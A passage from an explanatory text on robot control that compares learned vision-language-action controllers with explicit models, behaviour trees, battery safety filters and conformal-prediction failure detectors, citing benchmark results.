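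A real robot arm can be robust without forecasts. *RobustVLA* (2025) trained a controller to produce consistent movements when its images or instructions varied, and to tolerate errors in those movements. With only 25 demonstrations, its success rate under four types of disturbance was 65.6 percentage points higher than pi-0's. In the earlier simulator tests, disturbing the movements had reduced performance more than other disturbances did, so a robot can fail in execution even if it has selected the right action.

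### What a wrong or late model costs

An explicit model can make a robot less reliable if the robot relies on it over its camera images. Singh and Kanjilal shuffled the positions in their controller's object list but left the camera images correct, and the success rate fell from 96.5 to 21.5 per cent. The drop shows that the controller uses the list even when the camera images contradict it. A planner whose map has the button on the wrong wall would have a similar problem.

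Errors also build up when each prediction depends on the one before. If each predicted result is right 95 per cent of the time, all 20 in a chain are right only 36 per cent of the time. A robot can limit this error by observing again and replanning after each step. Predictions may also be least accurate in the surroundings where the robot most needs them. Zhang and colleagues found that Cosmos Policy predicted images well under noise and odd lighting, but some unfamiliar backgrounds badly distorted its predictions.

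Forecasting also slows controllers, as Mai and colleagues found, but the delay depends heavily on the settings. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, LingBot-VA took 5.2 seconds per set of movements with its simulator settings and about half a second with the settings meant for real robots, which require less computation.

A plan can also stop working when the situation changes. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* had five controllers replay movements from an undisturbed run after something had changed. Their success rates were 16.8 to 40.8 percentage points lower than when they ran normally. Looking more often doesn't fully solve this problem. On five changes that called for a new plan, average success was 21.6 per cent when controllers carried out each set of movements in full before looking again, 24.1 per cent when they looked halfway through, and 19.2 per cent when they looked after every eighth of the set.

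### What a model allows

In return, a robot with a model can detect some mistakes before making them. Suppose the battery robot is carrying a tray in its only hand. If the planner's entry for pressing the button requires a free hand, the planner can compute before the robot sets off that the robot must put the tray down first. The reflex robot would detect the problem only at the button, or would knock the tray against it.

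A model also lets a robot adapt without retraining. When the button stops working, the planner needs only one corrected entry, while the robot with cached values adjusts only after dozens of failed presses. Large controllers can learn to cope with a new kind of obstacle, but they need examples. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, further training on ten demonstrations for each of eight tasks raised pi-0.5's success rate on other tasks with blocked paths from 19.8 to 96.3 per cent. The same training raised success with a moved camera only from 8.1 to 20.8 per cent. A planner needs no demonstrations to go round an obstacle that its sensors have detected and put on the map.

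### Behaviour trees

Qin and colleagues argue that vision-language-action models can't by themselves reliably track progress, adjust their plans and recover from failures. One remedy is to put a small explicit program, such as a **behaviour tree**, around the learned controller. A behaviour tree arranges actions and checks in branches and runs through them many times a second. Each branch returns success, failure or "still running". Some branches carry out their parts in order and stop if one fails, while others try alternatives until one succeeds.

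A tree for the battery robot could look like this:

1. If the battery is charging, do nothing else.
2. If the robot is not yet past the door, check whether the door is open.
   - If it is open, drive through.
   - If it is shut, press the button and wait five seconds for the door to open.
   - After two failed presses, call for help.
3. Once past the door, drive to the charger and dock.

If the button is dead, the robot with the tree presses it twice and then calls someone, while the reflex robot keeps pressing until its battery runs out. The tree makes the link between button and door explicit by storing the result "door open" beside the action that should produce it. Engineers can read and edit that branch, or reuse it for another task, such as letting a visitor out. But the robot can't work out a new way in unless someone adds one to the tree or connects the tree to a planner.

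The robot will provably reach the charger if its sensors are right, each action eventually produces its result, and no action undoes a result that the robot still needs. This guarantee is much like Nilsson's for his rule lists. Builders can easily break it by accident. Without the check for being past the door, the tree would send the robot back to press the button if the door swung shut behind it. If the builders move the button round a corner, the robot can't see the door from the button, so it will press twice and call for help even though the door is open.

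Nav2, a widely used navigation program for robots, runs on behaviour trees, so the format is practical. But we can't infer from its popularity how much reliability the checks add. In the calculation with 20 steps, perfect checks and one retry could raise the success rate from 67 to 99 per cent if failures are due to chance. A tree might also help with the bowl and the stove, since it could give the controller the two instructions one at a time. The controller would still have to turn on a stove with a bowl on it, a situation it may never have seen.

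### Safety filters

A **safety filter** sits between a controller and the motors. It uses a simple model to predict the result of each command. If the predicted result stays within a set limit, the filter lets the command through. Otherwise, it substitutes a safer one. The controller can be a large network that nobody understands, because the safety guarantee depends only on the filter.

For the battery robot, the filter could keep track of a margin:

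margin = charge − 20 − charge needed to reach the charger

Suppose driving uses 0.05 percentage points of charge per metre. The battery is at 26%, the charger is 40 metres away, and the learned controller starts driving the robot to a delivery point 60 metres farther from the charger. After the delivery, the battery would be at 23% and the 100-metre trip back would use 5 points, so the margin would be 23 − 20 − 5 = −2. The filter therefore sends the robot to charge before it reaches the delivery point.

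The proof is that the filter allows a movement only if the margin will still be zero or more afterwards. A margin that starts at zero or more therefore never becomes negative, and the robot can always get back with at least 20 per cent. Engineers use similar reasoning, under the name *control barrier functions*, to keep robots a safe distance from people and from each other.

The filter explicitly represents the link from driving to a flat battery. But the proof assumes that the estimate of 0.05 is right, that the charge reading is accurate and that the way to the charger is passable. If a thick carpet doubles the consumption, the robot may come back with less than 20 per cent even though the filter approved every movement. The guarantee also depends on the link from button to door, which the filter does not represent. If the button is dead, the robot will have enough charge to finish the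 trip but will be stopped by the shut door.

The Robotarium at Georgia Tech, for example, lets people all over the world run their own programs on its small wheeled robots, and a filter alters commands that would make the robots collide. Assuming accurate sensing is much safer there than in an office because an overhead tracking system supplies the robots' positions.

### Failure detectors

A **run-time failure detector** monitors a robot and raises an alarm when something seems to be going wrong. Some detectors compare an action's outcome with its expected result, which must be recorded explicitly. Others compare the controller's inner activity with its activity in earlier successful runs, so they can flag an unusual run without any information about what an action should achieve.

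*Conformal prediction* is a simple way to limit false alarms. The engineer records 99 successful runs, notes the highest "strangeness" score in each, and sets the alarm just above the 95th score from the bottom. If the next successful run is like the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. But if an errand has 20 steps, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64 per cent.

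This guarantee doesn't cover how many real failures the detector will miss. It also assumes that conditions haven't changed since the 99 runs, so it no longer holds after building work, when an engineer would most want it.

Detecting a change helps only if the robot responds well to it. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, pausing after a change raised average success by 18.9 to 28.1 percentage points for four of the five controllers tested and lowered it by 15.7 for OpenVLA-OFT. Moving the arm back to where it had been before the change made little difference to those four and lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success by 31.6 points. The gains from pausing are surprisingly large. Cosmos Policy reached 98.2 per cent, slightly more than the 97.5 per cent it scored with no disturbance. Pausing can't put a moved object back, so many of the disturbances may have ended while the arm was still. The experimenters also knew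 when each change happened, whereas a robot in use would have to detect this.
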